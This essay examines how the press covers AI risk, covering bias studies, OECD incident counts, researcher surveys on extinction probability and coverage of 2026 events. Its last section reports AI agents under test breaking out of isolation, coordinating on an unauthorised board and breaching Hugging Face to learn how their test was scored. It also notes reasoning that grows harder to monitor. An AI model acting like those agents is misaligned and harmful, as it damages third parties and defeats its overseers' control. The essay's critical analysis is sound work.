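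These results depend on five sites (Hot Air, NewsBusters, The Daily Caller, RedState and The Patriot Post), which supplied more than nine in ten of the right-wing articles. NewsBusters exists to expose liberal bias in the media, so it looks for the same bias in chatbots. Fox Business is classed as right-centre, with *Forbes* and *Fortune*, and that group wrote about socioeconomic and environmental harm more than any other (40.2%). Coverage of economic harm therefore doesn't fall steadily from left to right.

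The "least biased" American group has only five outlets. Benzinga, a site for investors, published more than half of the group's 463 articles, and another third came from Channel NewsAsia, which is Singaporean, and *The Economist*, which is British. In the 27-country study, the least biased outlets reported less on nearly every risk. Neutral journalists may be calmer, but stock market news is also unlikely to cover risks such as hate speech.

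Chi-square tests found that the differences between groups were larger than chance would produce. But these tests treat every article as a separate piece of evidence. If one editor at NewsBusters likes stories about woke chatbots, fifty such stories may all reflect that editor's preference, yet the tests count them as fifty independent observations.

### More incidents, but a smaller share of the news

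The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, counts events instead of articles, so a deepfake reported by thirty newspapers should count once. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI led to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. A commercial service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the incidents and hazards from the roughly 1,000 daily events that involve AI.

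According to OECD figures, reported AI incidents rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. Their share of all AI news fell slightly over that period, though OECD staff described it as stable at a January 2026 conference (OECD, 2026). Total AI news therefore grew at least as fast as incident reports.

Some rough arithmetic shows how this works. A thousand AI events a day is about 30,000 a month, and 324 is about 1.1% of that. Suppose the share in 2022 was 1.2%. The 92 incidents would then imply about 7,700 AI events a month. Incidents would have multiplied by 3.5 and all AI events by almost four, so the number of incidents would have more than tripled while the share went down. (The 1.2% is invented for the example.)

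Neither the share nor the number shows whether AI has become more dangerous to use, though people can quote the share to argue that the press is alarmist or the number to argue that AI is out of control. The OECD would also need to know how much people use AI, since three times as many incidents among ten times as many users would mean fewer incidents per user.

Part of the rise may also come from how the OECD counts events. In November 2024 it replaced its older software with language models, and it is still re-sorting earlier events with the new method, so 2022 and 2025 can be compared fairly only where that work is finished. The software also adds articles to an event for just four days, and the OECD warns that later articles may be counted as a separate event. A lawsuit that returns to the news every few months could count several times.

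Any such count misses harms that no newspaper reports. The AI Incident Database (2026), a separate collection that relies heavily on news reports, described a deliberate search for incidents that local media in Kosovo had covered but that got little or no attention abroad. Many of the new entries in that round would not have been added without this search. A similar search in another small country would presumably find more.

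The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) divides the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. A theme's share can shrink even as the number of reports about it grows. Because there are 3.5 times as many incidents overall as before, a theme that lost half its share would still have 1.75 times as many reports.

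### Is the North American press biased against AI?

Piper and Pearman compared the tone of AI news in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For North America, they used *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*. They used eight other outlets in total for the remaining regions.

About 33.1% of the North American AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of the same newspapers' other articles. In the other three regions, 12.8% to 14.7% of AI articles were negative, compared with 14.9% to 24.5% of other articles. The higher share of negative AI articles in North America supports the complaint that its journalists are hostile to AI only if the other articles are ignored.

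The researchers then used the keywords the language models had assigned to judge the lesson each article conveyed. An article counted as cautionary if at least one keyword was on a list of 13 words such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability". The share of AI articles that were cautionary was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than elsewhere. When the researchers compared articles with the same tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn, so no single newspaper accounted for it.

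This is why the researchers link most of the caution to North American journalism in general. After adjusting for tone, North American outlets still differed from those in China and India but were practically the same as those in the Middle East.

One problem with this explanation is that a negative tone could itself come from worry about AI. If reporters in New York are more suspicious of AI than reporters in Delhi, they will write more negative articles with more cautionary lessons. Comparing only articles with the same tone would then remove much of the difference the researchers wanted to measure. They acknowledge that their method can't establish causation.

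The second problem is the question put to the language models. Both wordings in the appendix ask how the story presents AI, not how negative the story is. That question suits articles about AI, but it makes much less sense for the comparison group, where some articles mention AI only in passing and others may not mention it at all. A model might have rated the whole article, or it might have answered literally, in which case the 40.8% describes how AI appears in other news and isn't evidence that North American newspapers are negative in general. The comparison group also isn't a sample of all news, since every article in it came up in the search for AI.

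The cautionary label is also broad. "Trust", "security" and "transparency" are on the list, so a positive story about a bank that uses AI to protect its customers could count as cautionary. The coefficients in the paper's appendix imply that, with the first version of the prompt, Gemini had about a 65% chance of labeling a North American article cautionary, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. That difference between models is bigger than the original gap between regions. But the regional gap appeared with both models, so it is more reliable than either percentage.

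Coverage in other regions is a questionable standard for judging whether North American newspapers are biased against AI. The Chinese outlets are *China Daily*, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba, a developer of AI models, bought in 2016. The Qatari government funds Al Jazeera. These outlets may have reason to cover AI favourably because their governments or owners are investing in it. North American newspapers could be more negative because they are unfair to AI, or because they are freer to criticise it.

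North American articles were most negative about AI in politics, and generally negative about its effects on law, media and entertainment. They were more positive about health care, finance, retail and computer chips. This suggests that the newspapers were not hostile to AI in general. Their own interests may partly explain the pattern, since journalists see AI as a threat to the media, among other industries.

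The study gives little support to the claim that North American newspapers single AI out for negative coverage. It also doesn't show that their caution is merely a habit, since an article can be negative because something bad happened.

### Nuclear weapons, climate and drama

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with ChatGPT but also a good deal of tension and doubt, and they think "hype" is too simple a word for the coverage.

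The newspapers' coverage has been called a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI and journalists take part in the struggle they report. The coverage presents AI as certain to change everything but leaves open whether the change will be good. All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts, which let them express fears about humanity's survival in terms readers already understood.

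Only 1.86% of risk articles mentioned AI's own environmental damage, so newspapers seem to have found climate change more useful as a comparison for AI than as a consequence of it. However, the two studies cover different outlets, and their years only partly overlap.

Magalhães criticises the newspapers for treating AI as inevitable, which he says served the interests of the big technology companies. He thinks journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies develop and release AI. Readers who don't share his politics may disagree with that remedy, but his point about inevitability doesn't depend on it. A journalist who assumes AI is coming whatever anyone does has little reason to ask whether a particular school or hospital should buy it.

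The nuclear comparison doesn't have to suggest helplessness. Governments have signed treaties that limit nuclear weapons and sent inspectors to check on them, so a reporter who makes the comparison could also ask who would inspect an AI laboratory. The study is a close reading of three newspapers and doesn't measure how many articles included such a question.

### What 2026 may have changed

All of these samples except the OECD's end by October 2024, before developers disclosed the break-ins and Amodei called for a slowdown. Some of the findings are more likely than others to still hold.

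The low rank of existential risk is among the most likely to have changed. It was only about one point behind content safety in 2022–24, and a few weeks of coverage of extinction warnings could close that gap. But content safety has also been in the news, with New Mexico suing Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual images of children that its chatbot Grok allegedly made. Societal risks led by so much that they probably still rank first.

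Repeating the 27-country study with the same method could miss much of what happened in 2026. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers would most naturally fall under "system and operational risks", one of the six categories that the researchers left out because GPT-4o sorted them poorly. In the MIT list, it would fall under system safety, and coverage of that category may well have grown since 2024. The contrast between left-wing articles about unreliable AI and right-wing articles about dangerously capable AI may also have weakened, because the break-ins gave both sides a real example of dangerous capability.

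Piper and Pearman expect North America's negative tone to persist, since it seems to be part of how its newspapers work. It is plausible that the gap between regions will last. Their finding that AI gets more favorable coverage than other news could change more easily, because the difference is less than eight points. CARMA, which tracked different outlets, already found a fall in optimistic AI coverage in the first half of 2026.

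The OECD's 2025 average of 324 incidents a month is almost certainly out of date. Its website listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when the newest entry was dated 10 November 2026, and its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 by 1 December. The total therefore grew by roughly 28 a day, or more than 850 a month. Some of the additions may be older events that the OECD has re-sorted, and the comparison assumes that the 2025 figure includes hazards. The OECD still states on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news.

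The entries for 1 December also show how broadly the software counts hazards and incidents. Its hazards include a warning that advanced AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. Its incidents include a test, with the safeguards turned off, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated network. That entry also mentions cyberattacks on Canadian government services, which seem to have their own entry on the same day.

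## What coverage leaves out about long-term risk

In the 27-country study, about 7% of the articles on AI's harms mentioned existential risk. That figure doesn't show whether newspapers neglect the subject, because nobody has established what the right share would be. To show that coverage leaves something out, a critic needs a record from outside the news of what informed people know or believe that a reporter could have used. Such records include surveys of AI researchers, the International AI Safety Report and AI developers' own documents. Each covers something different, so an article can reflect one well and another badly.

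### What AI researchers answered

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences what they expect from AI. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the results of the fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They got 2,052 replies, and 1,580 remained after they removed people they had invited by mistake. The Hungarian business site Portfolio described the survey in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

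The best-known question asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question (1,489 answers), 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter gave 1% or less, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

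A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The headline "Researchers' fear of extinction doubles" would be accurate about the median but would exaggerate how much researchers' views had changed. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half of them say 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%. In 2023 the share at or above 10% was already between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the wording. IFLScience quoted that range but called the 5% a "mean prediction", when the mean was more than three times as high.

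Only about one researcher in ten replied, and worried people may have been keener to do so. Commenting on the 2023 round in the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked what would follow if they were three times as likely to answer. If $s$ is the share of respondents who are worried and $r$ is how many times likelier they are to reply, the true share is

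$$x = \frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}$$

With $s = 0.40$ and $r = 3$, $x$ is 0.18, which Christiano rounded to 20%. With the new figure of 51% for $s$, $x$ is 26%. So even with a strong bias, about a quarter of the field would still give AI at least a 10% chance of ending or permanently disempowering humanity, though the median would be below 10%.

AI Impacts thinks the real bias is much smaller. In its methods *FAQ*, Grace says that the invitation doesn't mention risk, and that in 2023 about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This makes it hard to attribute the result to activists. It also means that many of the answers come from people who had barely considered the question, and 5% is a natural answer for someone who doesn't know but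 wouldn't rule something out. Grace calls the numbers rough estimates and says they are mainly useful for disproving the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### The international report and the companies' own words

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* synthesizes existing research on the abilities and risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. Its secretariat is split between Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Reporters can use it to check the evidence for a claim. It is less useful for finding out who believes the claim because, according to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its contributors or the governments that supported it. The chair is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose personal estimate of catastrophe appears as 20% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and a newspaper would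 be wrong to attribute that figure to the report. The report dates from February 2026, so it does not cover the break-ins of that summer.

AI developers' own documents are the hardest standard for a newspaper to ignore, since the companies are already its main sources. Anthropic plans to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report carried in The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. Lawyers tend to put every conceivable danger into such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But a business reporter who covers the offering without mentioning the warning omits something the company thought investors should know.

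The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Executives including Sam Altman and Anthropic's Daniela Amodei signed it in 2023.

### The Astra launch as a test

OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber capability and that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The second statement sounds more technical but may matter more for loss of control. People who can follow a model's reasoning have some chance of noticing a bad plan before the model acts on it, and that chance shrinks as the reasoning gets harder to read.

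TechRadar's launch story, which was mostly about forms and spreadsheets, included the point about monitoring. Reuters and Axios had already reported on the cyber danger before launch day. An editor who ran the cyber story on Tuesday could reasonably give it one line or none on Thursday, but a reader who saw only Thursday's story would learn little or nothing about the danger.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether one counts articles or outlets. A fair comparison would follow each outlet for about a week around the launch and record whether it explained the terms. Without an explanation, readers could take "Critical" to mean that the model is important or in poor condition, rather than able to attack computers without human help.

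### "A fringe opinion among industry experts"

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the alarm spread well beyond the industry. A Wall Street Journal article about that week, reprinted by Hindustan Times, described the belief that AI "will lead to extinction of the human race" as "a fringe opinion among industry experts" but cited no survey. Its closest support for this claim was an executive coach's account of an evening with about a dozen chief executives, none of whom took the threat seriously.

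Taken literally, the sentence is probably right. Someone who believes that AI *will* cause extinction should put the probability near 100%, and the AI Impacts figures limit how many researchers can hold that belief. The average answer was 18.2%, half of the researchers gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%. Even if everyone else gave the lowest answer that fits those figures, no more than about 14% of researchers could have answered 90% or higher, and the true share is surely much smaller. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, so the share who are nearly certain of extinction itself must be smaller still.

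But hardly any of the people in the news that week had said "will". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. About half of the surveyed researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment that high, but without his ten-year limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that most respondents in the 2023 round expected good outcomes on balance, and that many of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

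The Journal partly acknowledges this in its next sentence, which mentions experts who think AI could destroy humanity but consider it a "low-probability event". A ten per cent chance is low in the sense that the event probably won't happen, but it is far higher than the risk anyone accepts from a bridge or an airliner. Readers can't tell from "low-probability" which of these kinds of risk the experts mean.

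The survey is an imperfect check on the sentence. "Industry experts" might mean people at AI companies, and the survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading ones, which have been publishing less. Those researchers may be more or less worried than their academic colleagues. The ones who speak out are more worried, but they are self-selected. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, filmed 22 interviews with current and former laboratory staff and had published 12 by the time of SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The report notes that the makers concede the sample is unrepresentative.

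### How the numbers lose their conditions

Errors in the alarming direction are at least as easy to find. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), which the Washington State public affairs channel TVW aired without comment on the claim, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the median researcher's view as something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The researchers had answered a question that covered both extinction and disempowerment, in which people might survive without any say over their future. Their answers don't show how much of the 10% belongs to each outcome.

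The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) combines claims from two people. It attributes to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" an estimate of more than 10% that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". According to the article, only Hubinger gave that estimate, and it covered the next decade, so until about 2036. Coxon said "by the end of the decade" but gave no percentage.

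Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician sceptical of the doomsday claims, compares three such estimates in a note, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and shows how little they have in common. Hubinger's 10% has a ten-year limit. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50%, with no time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An article that lists only the percentages makes the three appear to disagree about one question, when each was answering a different one.

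The word "catastrophe" can also mislead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, with business as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and single hurricanes have caused losses above $100 billion.

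NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduced the experts' 18 ratings to one, a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm. If the 18 risks were independent and each were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. They are not independent, so the combined chance would be lower, but no lower than the largest single risk. NDTV therefore understated the experts' worry. It did give the threshold for catastrophe, but its headline was about the end of humanity, which is far worse than losing $100 billion.

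### What a fuller story would contain

An article that gets its percentage right can still leave a reader unable to judge it. The September coverage often lacked an account of how the disaster would happen, the basis of the probability, the range of expert opinion, or what anyone could do. (How often would take a content analysis to establish, and some outlets did much better than others.)

The causal path from AI to human extinction is the most difficult part to supply. The Los Angeles Times explained half of it, describing how companies and governments give AI agents more and more decisions, and how the agents may do dangerous things that nobody intended while pursuing goals that people set. Getting from there to the death of every human takes another step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even a catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of extinction, and that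 a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need an additional mechanism to eliminate the survivors. It also allows that extinction could come without a separate stage of collapse.

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* is one story that examines how software could kill 8.3 billion people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a much smarter system could trick a human into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggested that it could use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, countered that assembling a pathogen is like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that the prediction can't be tested.

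Larsen and Soares would probably reply that nobody can list the moves a much better player would make. That is a reasonable point about superintelligence, but it gives a journalist nothing to check, whereas Xing's objection is at least specific. A good article can include both and explain that the argument depends on how capable future systems become, which is what the experts disagree about.

One sentence would usually be enough to explain that these probabilities are judgements, because there are no past frequencies from which to derive them. Portfolio included that sentence, along with the response rate, the exact scope of the question and a warning that the answers were already more than 18 months old.

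*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists named experts' estimates of the probability of AI doom, from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and cautions that they don't all mean the same thing by doom. Smaller polls from autumn 2026 also found a wide range. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts, whose answers appear in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. In the Nordic poll, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, while others called the evidence very weak or declined to guess.

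| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Open-ended, or 100 years in one version | Median 10%, mean 18.2% |
| 272 international experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for each of 24 risks | To 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the risks |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century | More than four in ten gave at least 10% |
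| 50 Nordic experts, November 2026 | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future | Before 2050 | From low to 60–80%, and some gave no estimate |

Survey results on extinction risk depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was in the 40–60% range. People who attend such an event are not a representative sample, and neither are the staff who agree to be filmed talking about extinction.

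Remedies get the least space. The Journal's article mentions that some experts think "actions can be taken to stop it" but not what the actions are. NDTV reported that the Delphi study's figure applies if nobody introduces more safeguards, but left out the more useful finding that, with practical measures in place, the number of risks rated above 10% fell from 18 to five. *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, is a better model. It examines why one remedy, slowing development, would be difficult. One expert suggests that agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

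### False balance, and its opposite

The best-known explanation of how careful journalists can mislead is false balance, a problem identified in climate reporting. It means giving two sides equal room when the evidence mostly supports one of them. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff analysed 636 articles on global warming published in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it. By following the journalistic norm of balance, the reporters made a scientific consensus look like an open debate.

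A reporter on a deadline can't settle a scientific dispute, and quoting each side protects her against complaints of bias. Reporters covering AI also quote both sides. TVW followed Scher's warning with LeCun's view that fears of a takeover are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger.

The lesson from climate coverage only partly applies to AI, because AI researchers have no consensus on extinction risk for balanced reporting to distort. A story that reports serious disagreement about extinction is accurate. But two-sided stories misrepresent how opinion is spread, because they quote people at the extremes and leave out the large group in between, who put the risk at a figure such as 5% or 10% and carry on working.

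Some AI researchers hold views that fit neither side of a debate. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of them gave the worst outcomes a chance of 10% or more and still didn't choose a slower pace (51% gave that estimate and 63% chose the current pace or a faster one, which adds up to 114%). An interview with one of them could give readers arguments to weigh, such as that a slowdown wouldn't work, that rivals would carry on regardless, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

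The climate reporters' false balance made a near-consensus look like a split. The Journal's "fringe" sentence is closer to the reverse, since it presents divided opinion as a consensus. Both problems have much the same remedy, which is to report how opinion is distributed and where the figure comes from.

Commercial pressure works in the other direction. Horváthová's *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), a London School of Economics dissertation on how British newspapers portray AI as an existential risk, cites research finding that competition for readers encourages sensational headlines and appeals to fear. A percentage chance of human extinction makes a better headline than a survey's response rate, so an editor who needs to cut a paragraph will probably cut the one that gives the response rate.

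### The argument that the real gaps are elsewhere

Some critics think the press already gives extinction too much room and neglects labour, corporate power and AI's environmental costs. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, written about the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, reports the complaint that a focus on speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and violations of privacy and labour rights. The same critics distrust AI Impacts for its links to effective altruism and argue that its extinction question promotes the idea it is meant to measure. Grace replies that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they were asked about extinction.

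Horváthová adds a reason for suspicion. Her sources describe myths about a technology's power as an old marketing device, which can raise a company's value whatever its products can do. Companies that warn AI might end the world also imply that they have built something extraordinary. The staff who spoke to Palisade insisted that their fears were sincere, and they may well be. Sincere fears can still help the share price, though few companies would advertise a product by saying it might kill their customers.

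Surveys of researchers give the critics a good deal of support. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said so of dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, authoritarian control and rising inequality, but only 46% did of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In the Cybernews poll, 37.9% of researchers chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic upheaval. Fewer chose AI pursuing the wrong goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their primary concern.

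None of this contradicts the 10% median, just as a homeowner can worry daily about the mortgage and still insure against fire. It does suggest that a newspaper that reflected expert concern would print more about manipulation and inequality than about extinction, as most newspapers already do. Societal harms, including job losses, made up half of the coverage in the 27-country study. The complaint about labour therefore looks weak if it is about the amount of coverage, although articles that mention job losses may still include little about working conditions or who gains.

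The critics are on firmer ground about the environment, which appeared in under 2% of those articles. The Delphi panel included environmental harm among the five risks that would stay above its 10% line even with practical measures in place. Two of the other four were inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. By that standard all three of the critics' subjects deserve sustained coverage, and the environment gets the least. (Whether stories about extinction actually draw attention away from such harms is a question for experiments.)

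Long-term AI risk also includes questions of corporate and political power, which the dispute between the two camps tends to hide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the world's largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. That forecast involves neither rogue AI nor human extinction, so a reporter who equates long-term risk with extinction would have no reason to look for it, and neither would one who covers only current harms such as deepfakes.

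## The Hugging Face breach and the extinction warnings of 2026

Two events in 2026 brought existential risk, a minor subject in earlier coverage of AI's harms, to the top of the evening news. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Critics objected to the coverage of both events, often for opposite reasons.

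### How outlets described the July breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems. It believed that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it didn't know whose. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the system was its own. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards lowered, and it called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

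Most of the first articles drew on OpenAI's blog post but gave quite different impressions of who had done what. Axios had one of the plainest headlines, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). At Bloomberg, Metz wrote in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models had "inadvertently compromised" the systems. OpenAI hadn't meant to attack anybody, but by its account the models went after Hugging Face's database to get secret information they could use in the test, so "inadvertently" fits OpenAI much better than the models. At Fortune, the headline of Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) gave the models a motive, describing them as hacking Hugging Face "in order to cheat on an evaluation".

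"Rogue" was the most common word in the coverage. Reuters attributed it to OpenAI at the start of its story, which two Pakistani outlets ran with different headlines. Aaj TV's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) kept the attribution, while The Express Tribune's *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) put the phrase in quotation marks. Readers couldn't tell whether the marks meant that OpenAI had used those words or that the newspaper doubted them. Metz quoted the blog post at some length and didn't use "rogue." Scientific American wrote that the agent "ran amok" and freed itself from confinement.

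A man interviewed in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, an NPR story, described the agent in the most human terms. He said it "sort of thought to itself" about who would have the answers to its test, then decided to go to the teacher's house and steal the answer key. Listeners would have understood this at once. The word "blamed" in the headline, however, hints that OpenAI was shifting responsibility onto its software.

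On 26 August METR, the organisation that later assessed Anthropic, published its own investigation, and the findings weakened the comparison with a cheating pupil. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

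In July, Axios described the culprit as "one of its models", Fortune as two models and Reuters as "an autonomous agent". A model is the trained software and an agent is one running copy of it with a task to do, so two models can easily supply 1,200 agents. But describing a single AI reasoning alone gives a poor picture of 700 programs passing files to one another, and arguably a less worrying one.

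### The dispute over "going rogue"

In September the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, reminded journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised them to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. Anika Collier Navaroli took up the advice in her 22 October column for Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*.

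Navaroli describes a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by entering a surname and a room number, having remembered the trick from an earlier holiday. The child was good at spotting patterns and badly wanted to play a game, and nobody would report that the child had "escaped containment". She argues that companies describe their systems in human-like language because it removes accountability for the flaws that people designed into them, and that journalists make this worse when they borrow the language. She recommends asking people with degrees in statistics or computer science to explain how the system works.

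Her argument about responsibility is stronger than AP's statement about minds. A reader who is told that an AI "went rogue" does not learn who lowered the safeguards, who designed the isolation that failed, or who should pay for the damage. Reporters covering an oil spill or a train crash would ask questions like these early on.

AP's statement drew immediate objections. Landymore (2026) covered the backlash for Futurism in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, with little sympathy for the objectors. A Russian article, *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (Can we say that AI "thinks" and "understands"?, 2026), set out their arguments more fully. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic complained that a style guide shouldn't draw such confident conclusions about metaphysics. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people use mental language without meaning it literally.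 AP itself had given human qualities to Optimus Prime, a robot, in a review of a *Transformers* film. Dean Ball of OpenAI went furthest. He claimed that today's systems clearly do think and understand, and that a definition of thinking is too narrow if it excludes software that solves hard mathematical problems.

All three work for AI companies, which benefit when the public believes that their products think, so their arguments need checking. Shevlin's holds up. The Russian article offers "the system correctly interprets the request" as a more neutral version of "the system understands the task", but interpreting is a mental activity too, so the example inadvertently supports him. Even the title of METR's investigation includes the words "reasoning" and "collaboration".

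The word "rogue" does not always imply a mind. Sailors, for example, call an abnormally large wave a rogue wave. "Escape" is similar, because gas escapes from pipes and the gas company is still responsible for the explosion. These words can hide human responsibility, but they don't have to if the same sentence names the company.

The best reply to Navaroli is that describing the breach as an ordinary software fault, or as something OpenAI did, is inaccurate because it leaves out the unauthorised behaviour that made the breach news. OpenAI had told its models to develop complex attacks as part of the test, but it hadn't told them to attack Hugging Face. METR's report also documents agents communicating and cooperating in ways that OpenAI had not authorised. Navaroli's hotel story leaves out this kind of behaviour too. A child who got into another guest's safe would be a closer comparison,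 because the hotel would want to know how the child did it as well as where the adults were.

A few words in a headline can change this a great deal. These three headlines, written here for comparison, all describe the same event:

| Headline | Who acts | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI escapes and hacks Hugging Face | The AI | OpenAI built the agents, lowered their safeguards and ran the test |
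| OpenAI breaches Hugging Face in security test | The company | Nobody at OpenAI chose the target or ordered the attack |
| OpenAI loses control of AI agents, which hack Hugging Face | Both | Why the controls failed |

The third is the most accurate, but also the longest at ten words. "Loses control" is a strong phrase, but 700 agents joining an attack that no one ordered seems to justify it. It also avoids any claim about what the agents thought or wanted.

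Philip Torr, an Oxford professor of engineering science, told Scientific American that the breach was interesting because it showed "the problem of misspecified goals". People set a goal, and the software pursued it by means that nobody had effectively ruled out. This explanation requires neither malice nor an accident, because the fault lies in the relation between the goal and the way the software pursued it. That is harder to fit into a headline, but one sentence about it in each article would have helped readers a great deal.

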